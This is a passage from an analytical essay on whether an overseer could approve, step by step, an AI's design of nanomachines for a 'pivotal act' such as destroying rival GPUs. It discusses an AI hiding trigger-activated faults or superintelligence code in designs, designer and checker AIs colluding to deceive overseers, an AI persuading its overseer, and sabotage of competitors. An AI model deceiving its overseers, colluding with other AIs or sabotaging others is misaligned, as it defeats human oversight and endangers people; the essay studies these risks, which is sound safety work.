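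A medieval craftsman could hold his hand in front of an air conditioner's vent and learn that the machine cools the room, but not what else it does. Engineers in the 1930s were in much the same position when they adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants. The earlier gases were poisonous or flammable, and the new ones seemed harmless in ordinary use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where nobody had thought to check for harm.

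The craftsman could also learn why the machine works if somebody showed him what happens to a gas in a piston. In his reply to the list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano thinks it quite possible that AI systems will build most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and inquiry, much as human scientists do. If so, an AI could hand over the experiments along with the design, and the overseer's chemists could repeat them, though that would not help with anything the AI knew but left out.

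### Is checking easier than inventing?

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, and a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Testing whether a GPU is good is also far easier than building a good one.

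John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people get this impression from an unrepresentative set of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that computer scientists who believe checking is easier have mostly thought about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is a program that halts. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

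One reader answered with the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Making such a pile is easy, and although checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard, the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth replied that this works badly against an opponent who is looking for cases that will fool both the customer and the customer's test. He thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, and that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

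Others in the discussion noted that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Programmers hold a contest to write C code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves, and one participant in the discussion found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks in some of the entries after an explanation. But a checker that only finds flaws never establishes that none remain. Another reader offered what seems the best way to reconcile the two sides, suggesting that they were right about different things. Finding a flaw is harder than confirming it, and showing that something works in every case is harder than showing that it works in one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes down to how easy checking is.

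Experience with the AI systems of 2026 supports Christiano, at least for software. The post *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, which goes through Yudkowsky's list point by point, rejects point 30 because AI systems are now much better than its author at security research, yet do almost nothing he wouldn't understand if they explained it. But he can rerun his software and repair it after a mistake. One commenter defended Yudkowsky with the GPU example, arguing that people might need months or years to understand such a design deeply and be sure that it targeted only GPUs and not, say, humans or the AI's off-switch. This is a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's, since it implies that people could check the design if they had enough time.

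### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can trust a formal proof that nobody has followed. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program checks every step. So the overseer has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model, and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had formalised many of the proofs in Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People had to judge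 the others by reading them.

Reading OpenAI's manuscripts has been slow. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours. A single wrong sign had broken a central argument and a construction that two other papers used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and OpenAI revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven interesting, one of which had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague of its writer who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. With a correct Lean proof, he could have trusted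 the theorem without understanding the paper.

Lean does not check that the theorem is the one people had in mind. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless, but people had been studying one argument while Lean had checked another.

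No tool could check a whole nanosystem the way Lean checks a proof. The relevant laws of physics are known, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so a simulator has to approximate. Someone would also have to specify exactly what counts as a GPU, what counts as harm, and everything the devices might encounter outdoors. Software developers have a milder form of this problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI to write code, argues that any automatic check is only a stand-in for what people want, and that training an AI against the check widens the gap between the two.

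A proof checker could settle whether a nanosystem's assembly instructions would produce exactly the arrangement of atoms in the blueprint, assuming every instruction worked. It could also settle whether a device's internal logic would ever order an attack when its sensors reported something not on an approved list. Chemists would still have to find out whether each instruction works, and somebody would have to establish that only GPUs produce the sensor readings on the list.

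### A device of a billion atoms

In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky complained that people stay optimistic by never being specific. They imagine a helpful AI handing over recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He thought the conflict between power and safety becomes obvious once somebody imagines megabytes of instructions going to tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place, because "no human could possibly check what all those instructions were supposed to do".

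Checking a large machine takes less work than its number of atoms suggests, because most of the machine is repetition. Suppose a device of a billion atoms has 100,000 parts of 10,000 atoms each, but only 1,000 kinds of part. The overseer's chemists would have to examine 10 million atoms, or 1 per cent of the total. If each kind took one person a day, twenty chemists could finish in ten weeks. Checking the connections between parts would take longer. If each part touched six others, there would be 300,000 points of contact, and at an hour each they would take a hundred engineers about a year and a half. These numbers are invented, but they show that the job might be feasible, though large. Engineers already approve chips such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, by relying on repeated blocks and on software that checks the design.

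A year and a half might be too long if competitors are close behind, and it covers only the device's construction. The overseer also has to know that the device does what she asked and nothing else.

Checking whether the device does what she asked is fairly simple. Technicians can put some devices in a sealed chamber with a GPU and see whether the GPU stops working. If the devices are meant to work on every kind of AI chip, in dust and in the cold, the technicians can test them under those conditions too. This is the kind of check Christiano has in mind, and it doesn't require the chemists to understand the device.

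Showing that a device does nothing else means ruling out every other effect in every situation it might encounter. Statistics can help limit the risk of accidental faults. If *n* independent devices all behave correctly, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 3 in *n*. A device made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so a trillion would weigh only 0.02 grams. If all trillion worked, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate was below about 3 in a trillion. But 20 tonnes of devices, the amount suggested earlier for destroying the world's AI chips, would contain 10²¹ of them, and up to 3 billion could still be faulty. That might not matter, since they would weigh less than a ten-thousandth of a gram in total, unless a faulty device could copy itself.

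Statistical testing does not help find deliberate faults. A device might behave perfectly until it received one particular 64-bit signal, and testers who tried a million signals a second would need about 580,000 years to try them all. They would have to find the mechanism by reading the design, and the mechanism could be small. Drexler's four-million-atom arm, for example, would take up only 0.4 per cent of this device.

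The overseer could require the designer to explain the purpose of every part, and reject any design with an unexplained part. That would catch an extra arm. It might not catch a small change to the rule for recognising GPUs, because the parts that did the damage would all have a legitimate purpose.

### Simulations, sealed tests and devices that cannot copy themselves

Before anyone builds a device, simulations of its parts can suggest whether a bearing is stable, how far an arm will wobble, and how the device's surface will react to oxygen. Chemists could run these simulations on software that the designing AI had not used, so that a design which exploited an error in one program would be less likely to pass in another. The simulations may still be inaccurate, and even an accurate simulation of each part would miss reactions with substances that nobody included and faults that appear only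 when the parts work together.

A sealed test uses real chemistry, so it can expose errors that every simulator shares. But even in a chamber full of pacemakers, bacteria and plants, technicians would learn little about harm that builds up slowly or appears only when trillions of devices act at once. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, would have passed such a test. If the designer wanted to deceive the technicians, the devices might also do no harm until they were outdoors, for example by waiting for sunlight.

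The remaining mistakes would do less harm if the devices could not copy themselves, and the overseer might be able to confirm this limit without understanding the whole design. Drexler's simple assembler has about 20 million atoms, so a device with far fewer probably couldn't build a copy of itself unaided. Chemists could check a device's size by weighing it. If it had a billion atoms, fifty times as many as the assembler, they would have to look for the machinery needed for copying, such as arms, reactive tools and an intake for raw material. Small size is not a complete guarantee, because some viruses have only about a million atoms and multiply by using the machinery of the cells they infect.

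Devices that cannot copy themselves can still be unsafe. Twenty tonnes of them with a bad recognition rule could do a great deal of damage before they wore out. But the overseer could release a small trial batch first, which would test how the devices behave in the open world much better than any chamber could.

An overseer could also make designs easier to check by restricting what the AI may submit. Many websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation that cannot express anything dangerous. An overseer might accept only devices made from a library of tested parts and reject everything else without reading it. This would rule out strange designs that work for reasons nobody understands and, if point 30 is right, every design powerful enough for a pivotal act.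 Yudkowsky has not shown that point 30 holds for nanosystems, and it is far from obvious, since engineers have built very powerful machines from parts they understood well.

### AI checkers and the risk of collusion

The checking would go faster if other AI systems did most of it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains that this might work because he would find it much easier to judge whether a bug pointed out by a language model was real than to find the bug himself.

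Mathematicians have begun to use AI this way. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking AI to check a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had doubted for some time. This is good evidence that the mistakes an AI reports can be worth an expert's time, though it comes from one person's informal trial and doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed. An overseer could estimate how many flaws a checker misses in nanosystem designs by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds, but a flaw hidden by a more capable AI might be much harder to find than the planted ones.

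In point 35, Yudkowsky argues that an AI checker might deliberately approve a dangerous design. Suppose the AI designing a nanosystem secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI checking the design secretly wants paperclips. The designer may not know what the checker wants, but it could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gains by staying silent about the danger. Yudkowsky thinks no human-level intelligence could verify it, so people could not take part in the bargain.

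In a simpler version of the story, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the nanosystem. The new superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would recognise the code, but the people would not. At a hundred atoms per bit, a device of a billion atoms could store little more than a megabyte, while today's large AI models take up hundreds of gigabytes. A system of that size would have to be spread over hundreds of thousands of devices, each carrying a different piece, and an overseer could prevent that by requiring all the devices to be identical. But a short program that fetched or built the rest would still fit in one device.

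To guard against collusion, Drexler proposes using varied systems that only answer questions. An overseer of nanosystem design could apply this by giving each checker one part to examine, without telling it who designed the part or letting it remember earlier parts. In training, the checker would be rewarded for each flaw it found that a human confirmed. Such a checker would have little chance to recognise an offer to collude and no obvious reason to care about the distant future. But a checker that sees only one part cannot notice a fault in how the parts work together, so some checkers would have to see the whole design.

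She could use several checkers for that, since one honest report would expose the scheme. If each of ten checkers had an even chance of reporting a planted fault, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stayed silent would be about 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky doubts they would be independent, because he thinks sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. Ten checkers that reached the same decision for the same reason would be no better than one. His objection is strongest for systems that can verify each other's commitments. It is much weaker if an AI can find hidden flaws in a molecular machine long before it gains that ability, and neither he nor Drexler has shown which ability would come first.

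For some checks, the overseer can use a program too simple to collude, as mathematicians use Lean to check proofs. Such a program could compare two devices to see whether they were identical, or confirm that a design used only parts from the library. It could not judge whether the recognition rule would ever mistake a pacemaker for a GPU, or whether somebody could disguise a GPU as a pacemaker. Judging those things would require knowing a good deal about both machines and people.

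## How many experiments the design would need

If an overseer cannot tell from a blueprint what a device will do, she can ask for trials. How much evidence she gets depends on how many trials the work involves, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree widely about that number.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect an AI far smarter than people to need a long testing phase, because they think most of the difficulty is in the thinking. They add in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that the book's argument does not depend on this guess, because they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without nanotechnology. The argument that nanotechnology is too hard for an AI limited to approved steps depends on the guess much more.

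### Thinking in place of testing

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that faster thought does not speed up everything. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times as fast would cut the trip to 1.2 hours, but no vehicle could cut it below one hour. In research, the hour in the shop corresponds to waiting for results.

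They think an AI could shorten this wait as well. It might find the answer in old data, or run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It might also pack several tests into one and untangle the data afterwards, which makes sense if the extra analysis takes less time than running the tests separately. It could improve the equipment, for example by ordering one bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. If it could not choose between ten theories, it could build a device that would work under any of them. Engineers did something similar when they programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

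Yudkowsky and Soares also use Einstein to show how much can be learned from existing data. His theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not, so they say careful people could have accepted it before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse.

These are good reasons to expect an AI to need fewer experiments than people do, but how many fewer depends on what people have already measured. Astronomers had tracked Mercury for centuries, whereas Moriarty's team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Another of their examples, the Human Genome Project, finished two years early and did most of its mapping in the last two years. It sped up because its methods and equipment improved, and many machines could work side by side because its scientists were repeating one kind of measurement. But a nanofactory's designers would often need one result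 before they could choose the next test.

### The case for many tries

Critics think there is too little data to start from. One of them grants in the forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* that an AI may learn from much less data than people need, but says it cannot learn from none. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because manufacturers have measured every chip on it. Nobody has such measurements for the parts of nanomachines. The critic therefore expects that good laboratories would have to build prototypes and report in detail how they fail. An AI could not easily disguise this work as other research, because only experiments on nanomachines would provide the data.

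In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal expects new obstacles at every step. After a tool has placed one pair of carbon atoms, it must place the next pair without getting stuck, and the machine will later need a supply of carbon and a source of energy. Much of the practical work is finding out why the last experiment failed, and a theory of chemistry would not reveal some causes, such as a colleague contaminating the samples.

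*Contra EY*, another reply to Yudkowsky, uses history to estimate the delay. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to go from a working prototype to sinking a warship, and the atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's theory of relativity. The post estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people. But these intervals include long periods when few people were working on the problem. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and less than seven years later a well-funded project had built the bomb.

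In another forum discussion, one participant imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and effectively no new experiments. The participant gave them about a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology. Another participant, who runs a company trying to develop it, said they would certainly fail, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. That comparison is unfair, since published chemistry contains a great deal of evidence about molecules. The company's founder argued more convincingly that many published results are wrong, and that scientists without a laboratory could not tell which ones.

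In a reply to *Making Nanobots*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky argues that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to rule out AlphaFold. At the time, Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve protein folding for specially chosen proteins, which would fold more predictably than natural ones. Another reader answered that AlphaFold still makes mistakes, and that mistakes would accumulate over the steps of an untested design. A design with 50 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, would have about an 8 per cent chance of working.

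If the AI included two independent versions of every step, the chance of success would rise to about 88 per cent. Another reader had this kind of design in mind, with many alternatives of which only some need to work. But two versions that rely on the same wrong belief about chemistry will fail together, and perhaps only an experiment would reveal the mistake.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long the work would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, who expects molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" after a large population of superhuman AIs starts inventing new technologies. The article proposes checking such forecasts by defining the technology precisely, assuming a certain number of AIs with certain abilities, and calculating how long they would take. Epoch AI found only one public example of such a calculation,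 for solar power. Until somebody does one for nanosystems, both the short testing phase and the 30 years are guesses.

### What simulation can replace

An AI could not replace the experiments with exact simulations, because these would take far too much calculation. An exact description of a group of electrons needs a number for every combination of positions they could occupy. With a grid of ten points in each direction, the 28 electrons of one sodium atom and one chlorine atom would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

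Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory, or DFT, replaces individual electrons with their overall density. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, *N*. The GW method, which physicists use mainly for the electronic properties of solids, treats the electrons' effects on one another more accurately. Coupled cluster, in its standard form, is the usual benchmark for small molecules. The table assumes that a calculation on 100 outer electrons takes a 128-core computer one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with either GW or coupled cluster.

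| Method | Cost grows as | 100 electrons | Protein of 100 amino acids (about 4,000 electrons) | Million-atom diamond machine (4 million electrons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | *N*³ | 1 minute | 44 days | 120 million years |
| GW | *N*⁴ | 100 minutes | 490 years | 490 trillion years |
| Coupled cluster | *N*⁷ | 100 minutes | 31 million years | 3 × 10²⁸ years |

Each computing time is for one fixed arrangement of atoms, with no water around the protein. Larger computers would help, but the methods whose computing requirements grow fastest would still be impractical.

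Designers can avoid calculating everything at once, however. Some versions of DFT neglect the influence of distant electrons, so the computation they need grows roughly in proportion to the size of the system, and researchers have used them on systems of about a million atoms. Designers could also calculate only the hundred or so atoms around a reaction and treat the rest of the machine as springs. One reader of *Making Nanobots* compared this to electronics, where engineers simulate a transistor in detail and then use a simple summary of it to design the circuit. The parts may also be smaller than Drexler's sketches suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares report that a later attempt to draw a manipulator arm atom by atom needed only 2,596 atoms instead of millions.

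A summary of a part is useful only if it is accurate. Another reader of the post quoted Drexler's remark that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel. Engineers pull on a sample until it breaks, then use the result to design bridges. So an AI could design a machine without a complete theory of its materials, but someone would still have to test samples of them.

The methods are also inexact. The simplest kind of DFT is often wrong by a factor of two about a solid's band gap, which helps determine how it conducts electricity, and even a careful GW calculation is about 8 per cent off for diamond. In mechanosynthesis, the error rate depends on the difference, Δ, between the energy barriers of the intended reaction and the most likely wrong one. If heat drives both reactions, the wrong one happens about e^(−Δ/*kT*) times as often as the right one. At room temperature *kT* is about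 0.026 electronvolts (eV), so keeping errors to one in 100 million requires a Δ of about 0.48 eV.

Suppose the calculation overestimates that difference by 0.1 eV, which is not unusual for DFT. The true error rate would be 48 times higher, and a device of a billion atoms would have about 480 faults instead of ten. A designer who required a calculated difference of 0.6 eV would still meet the target after the same mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that a clever AI would design this way. But the wider margin rules out some reactions, which shortens a list that Smalley already thought too short, and it doesn't protect against a reaction that nobody thought to calculate.

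Machine learning has made the calculations much faster. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of over 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours. A neural network trained on them can estimate the energy and forces in a new molecule thousands of times faster than DFT, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. For ordinary organic molecules, the best networks usually come within about 0.04 eV of DFT. They are less accurate when a molecule gains or loses an electron or when its electrons pair up differently, which matters because many of the reactive tools for building diamond have unpaired electrons. The networks also reproduce any errors in DFT itself.

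Even a fast network could not simulate enough of a machine's working life to find rare faults. At the speed Drexler hoped for, one operation of an arm lasts a microsecond. If the network needs ten microseconds per atom for each step, and each step covers a millionth of a billionth of a second, simulating one operation of a million-atom machine would take a single processor about 320 years, or a thousand processors about four months if they shared the work perfectly. Observing an error that happens once in 100 million operations would take about 100 million such simulations, while a real arm could do that many operations in 100 seconds. Simulation is therefore most useful before anyone has a working machine. After that, experiments are a much faster way to find rare faults.

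### A million failed attempts

Developers often train an AI on tasks where it can fail many times at little expense. A program learning Go, for example, can play an enormous number of games against itself and learn from its losses. In point 11 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that nobody could train an AI this way to build nanotechnology, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. They would also take about 19,000 years at one attempt a week. He adds that nobody could make a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs, because people would notice.

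Yudkowsky concludes that the AI has to gain the ability by training on tasks that are easier to train on, then carry it over to a task it has never practised. Its good behaviour has to carry over just as far, from training, where mistakes are safe, to work where they might kill people. He thinks developers have no reliable way to ensure this.

The point is convincing for the project as a whole, but less so for its parts. An AI can practise choosing linkages millions of times in a simulator, and the protein-design programs already succeed on targets that were not in their training data. In those tasks, the AI's ability doesn't have to generalize as far. It has to generalize furthest for decisions that occur only a few times in a project, such as when to give up on diamond.

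Approval-based training avoids part of the problem, because the agent learns from the overseer's ratings of its proposals instead of from a million failed factories. But the overseer has not seen such failures either, so she has to base her ratings of an unfamiliar design on general chemistry, small experiments, or advisers with the same lack of experience.

### Laboratories run by robots

Robots could make the small experiments much cheaper. In 2023 an automated laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, tried to make 58 inorganic materials in 17 days, and its operators reported success with 41. Other chemists re-examined the data, disputed many of the identifications and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the software had trouble identifying the results. An overseer who relied on automatic reports would also have trouble knowing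 what the robots had made.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. The system tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent. People still handled the ingredients and improved the procedures.

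Such laboratories suit Drexler's protein route better than the diamond one. A robot can fill hundreds of tiny wells with liquid at once, but a microscope in a vacuum works on one site at a time with a tip that often needs repair. titotal thinks that a robotic laboratory large enough to remove the human bottlenecks would itself be a massive project, which the AI would have to complete without nanotechnology. *Making Nanobots* argues against quick design but predicts that advances in robotics and automated production will weaken that case over the coming decades.

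### What this means for approval

If thought alone were enough, the AI could hand over a finished design within days. The overseer would have no record of failures and partial successes to learn from, and she might be unable to follow the AI's reasoning. But she could still ask for tests that the AI considered unnecessary, perhaps having the linkages made first, then one arm, then a small machine. The design would remain mysterious only if she had no time for these tests.

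If the design needed many experiments, the overseer would get evidence as the work went on, and she could approve most of the experiments as safe tests. The work would be slow, but an AI that needed nobody's approval would have to wait for the same results. The main limit is the number of rounds, meaning batches of experiments that must wait for the previous batch. Yudkowsky gives the leading developers at most two years, which is enough for 104 rounds of a week each. If the overseer took two extra days to approve each round, 81 would fit.

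Her delay would matter much more in a fast laboratory. With rounds of one hour, an unrestricted AI could complete about 17,500 in two years, while an AI that waited two days for each approval could complete about 360. She could avoid most of this delay by approving a family of experiments in advance, if she could set limits within which all of them were safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe ways of saving experiments, but these would make her job harder. An AI might be able to interpret ten tests packed into one when she could not. A device built to work under ten different theories has parts that serve no purpose under the true one, so she could not reject a part just because it seemed useless. They also suggest a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for slow humans to carry out its instructions, but this would remove the people who could refuse.

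Long projects are also hard to hide, because the developers would need unusual equipment, and suppliers and staff would learn something about the work. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting a hostile AI that was trying to build nanomachines. Detection would also threaten a well-meant pivotal act, because rivals could copy the work or a government could seize it. Requiring approval would increase this risk only by making the project take longer.

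Premise 6 therefore depends on the AI doing most of the design by thinking, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose that for every round the AI needs, the overseer wants three more so that she can see intermediate designs tested. In two years of weekly rounds, she could finish a project that needed up to 26 of the AI's own rounds, while an unrestricted AI could finish one that needed up to 104. Requiring approval would change the outcome only for projects that needed more than 26 rounds and at most 104. With a lead of three months, the corresponding numbers are 3 and 13.

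The range widens as the AI's reasoning becomes harder to follow. If the AI made larger leaps between experiments, the overseer might want twenty extra rounds for each of the AI's own, and she could finish only projects that needed about five rounds or fewer. Shorter rounds would let both the AI and the overseer do more. The result would depend as much on laboratory equipment and the developers' lead over their rivals as on the AI's intelligence.

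## Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

If no machine could build useful parts one molecule at a time, Premise 4 would be false, and nobody could melt the world's GPUs with nanomachines. Yudkowsky's case against weak AI might still hold, because he uses nanomachines to illustrate a level of difficulty. He needs only some act that would stop every other developer and that is too hard for an AI limited to approved steps.

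Proof that molecular nanotechnology cannot work would help defend limiting AI to approved steps if an easier act were enough to stop other developers. It would also help, though the outlook would be grimmer, if every other act of that difficulty failed too, because then an unrestricted AI could not stop them either, and nothing would be lost by restricting it. The objections to nanomachines give little reason to expect either result. For example, the tendency of tiny parts to stick together in a vacuum is a problem for a molecular factory but not for a gene therapy or a computer worm.

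### A threat with many routes

Yudkowsky and Soares defend nanotechnology at length in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They think a superintelligence would probably find some technology at least as powerful, and that "humanity just loses". But in the second part of the book, a story about an AI that takes over the world, they deliberately gave the AI no general ability to build things with atomic precision, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis.

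Nanotechnology is much less important as a threat because an AI that wants to overpower people can use whatever works. If it had ten independent methods, each with a one-in-five chance of succeeding, at least one would work about 89 per cent of the time. Without nanotechnology, it would have nine methods and the figure would fall to 87 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why refuting the story about diamondoid bacteria does not refute the book.

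A rescue leaves less room for error. Its planners could also turn to another act if nanotechnology failed, but whichever act they chose would have to stop every dangerous project. If there were twenty projects, and the act had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, it would stop them all only about 36 per cent of the time. It would also have to spare bystanders, and the ban would have to last.

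One remark in the supplement is relevant to rescue. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with this technology and a lead of only months could destroy all its competitors, including other AIs. But they are describing what an AI might do for its own ends, and they don't discuss whether an overseer could approve the steps or what else might work if the technology were impossible.

### Cleverer people and copied people

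Arbital lists nanotechnology only as a route to other pivotal acts, so those acts are the natural substitutes for it in the argument. One is raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest people now. An expensive treatment that added 5 IQ points would not count. Arbital calls a widely used gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 a borderline case, presumably because it would change society without producing anyone smarter than today's best researchers.

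An overseer could approve this work much as regulators approve medicines. She could allow animal studies, then a small trial with volunteers, and test whether the volunteers got better at solving hard problems, without having to understand why the treatment worked. It would be harder to tell whether the treatment had also made them reckless, and she might be a poor judge of people much cleverer than herself. But they would still be human, and she would understand their motives far better than an AI's.

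Time is the main difficulty. If each trial took six months and had to wait for the one before, two years would allow only four. Editing embryos would take about twenty years to produce a researcher, because the children would have to grow up, and AI could not speed that up.

Another is uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. In Arbital's example of the fifty accelerated researchers, the AI has to design the scanner without simulating whole human brains to test it. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* suggested a more gradual version, in which a limited AI would build a system that copies living tissue, practising on samples with no brain or a very small one. People would then use the system without the AI, on increasingly complex animals and finally on themselves.

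This sequence would suit an overseer well because she could compare the copy with the original at each stage, for instance by checking that a copied mouse remembered a maze the living mouse had learned. But the commenter's scanner relies on nanotechnology. Without it, researchers would have to slice brains and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation would need.

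Computing power might be another obstacle. Running fifty people at 10,000 times normal speed takes as much computing as running 500,000 people at normal speed. If each of those 500,000 needed one H100, the project would take about 2.5 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If each needed a hundred, it would take two and a half times the total. Sceptics also argue that anyone with computers fast enough for this could already run an AI more capable than people.

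The scans themselves could be dangerous. Arbital's list of catastrophes includes a detailed brain scan that reveals how the brain's algorithms work and so leads quickly to an AI without human values. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that an AI built from only a few insights about brains might be very unlike a person. Even if an overseer correctly approved every scan, somebody could steal the data and use it to build such an AI.

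Even faithful copies would not make the world safe by themselves, since they would still have to solve alignment. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested that thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers might also watch AI projects around the world and intervene in particular places before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale.

### Sabotage with ordinary tools

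Arbital also lists preventing all hostile superintelligences, without specifying a method. In *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several proposed methods, including hacking competitors, turning the public against them and threatening them. He opposes using AI this way, but his list is useful for judging how much each method would demand of an overseer.

Security experts could read and test the code for a cyberattack, so an overseer could approve it, but the attack would probably not be enough to stop AI development. Stuxnet, a worm written for one Iranian uranium plant, broke perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges there. An attack on AI would have to reach every project, including those that keep their computers off the internet, and the owners would have backups and spare chips.

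The overseer could read every word of a propaganda campaign in advance and still not know how it would affect a country. Her judgement would also be less reliable than usual, because an AI that could persuade whole populations not to build AI could presumably persuade her to approve the campaign.

Physical sabotage doesn't require nanomachines either. Critch mentions drones that carry small charges to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Engineers could understand such drones and test them on a shed full of GPUs. The hard part would be getting them to every data centre against the wishes of the owners and their governments, and a better drone design would only partly solve that problem.

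### Critch's objection

Critch accepts that AI could kill everyone, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone builds a safe AI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He denies that the first team should therefore use its AI to destroy everybody else's hardware. He argues that well before that point, a company will have developed surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so the company would not have to act alone.

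He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intended to shut down its rivals by force would have to hire people who could tolerate that. Other institutions would distrust the company, and its staff would come to distrust each other. Its rivals, afraid for their property and perhaps their lives, would race harder and take more risks. If the company got a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before anybody could interfere. The overseer of an approval-bounded agent would probably work in that company and would have to judge the agent's steps under the same pressure.

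John Wentworth replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments have had plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation, he wrote, yet the world has not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to ban, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and dangerous viruses can't make people comparable amounts of money. He thought that planning to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after accounting for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the years of preparation for it.

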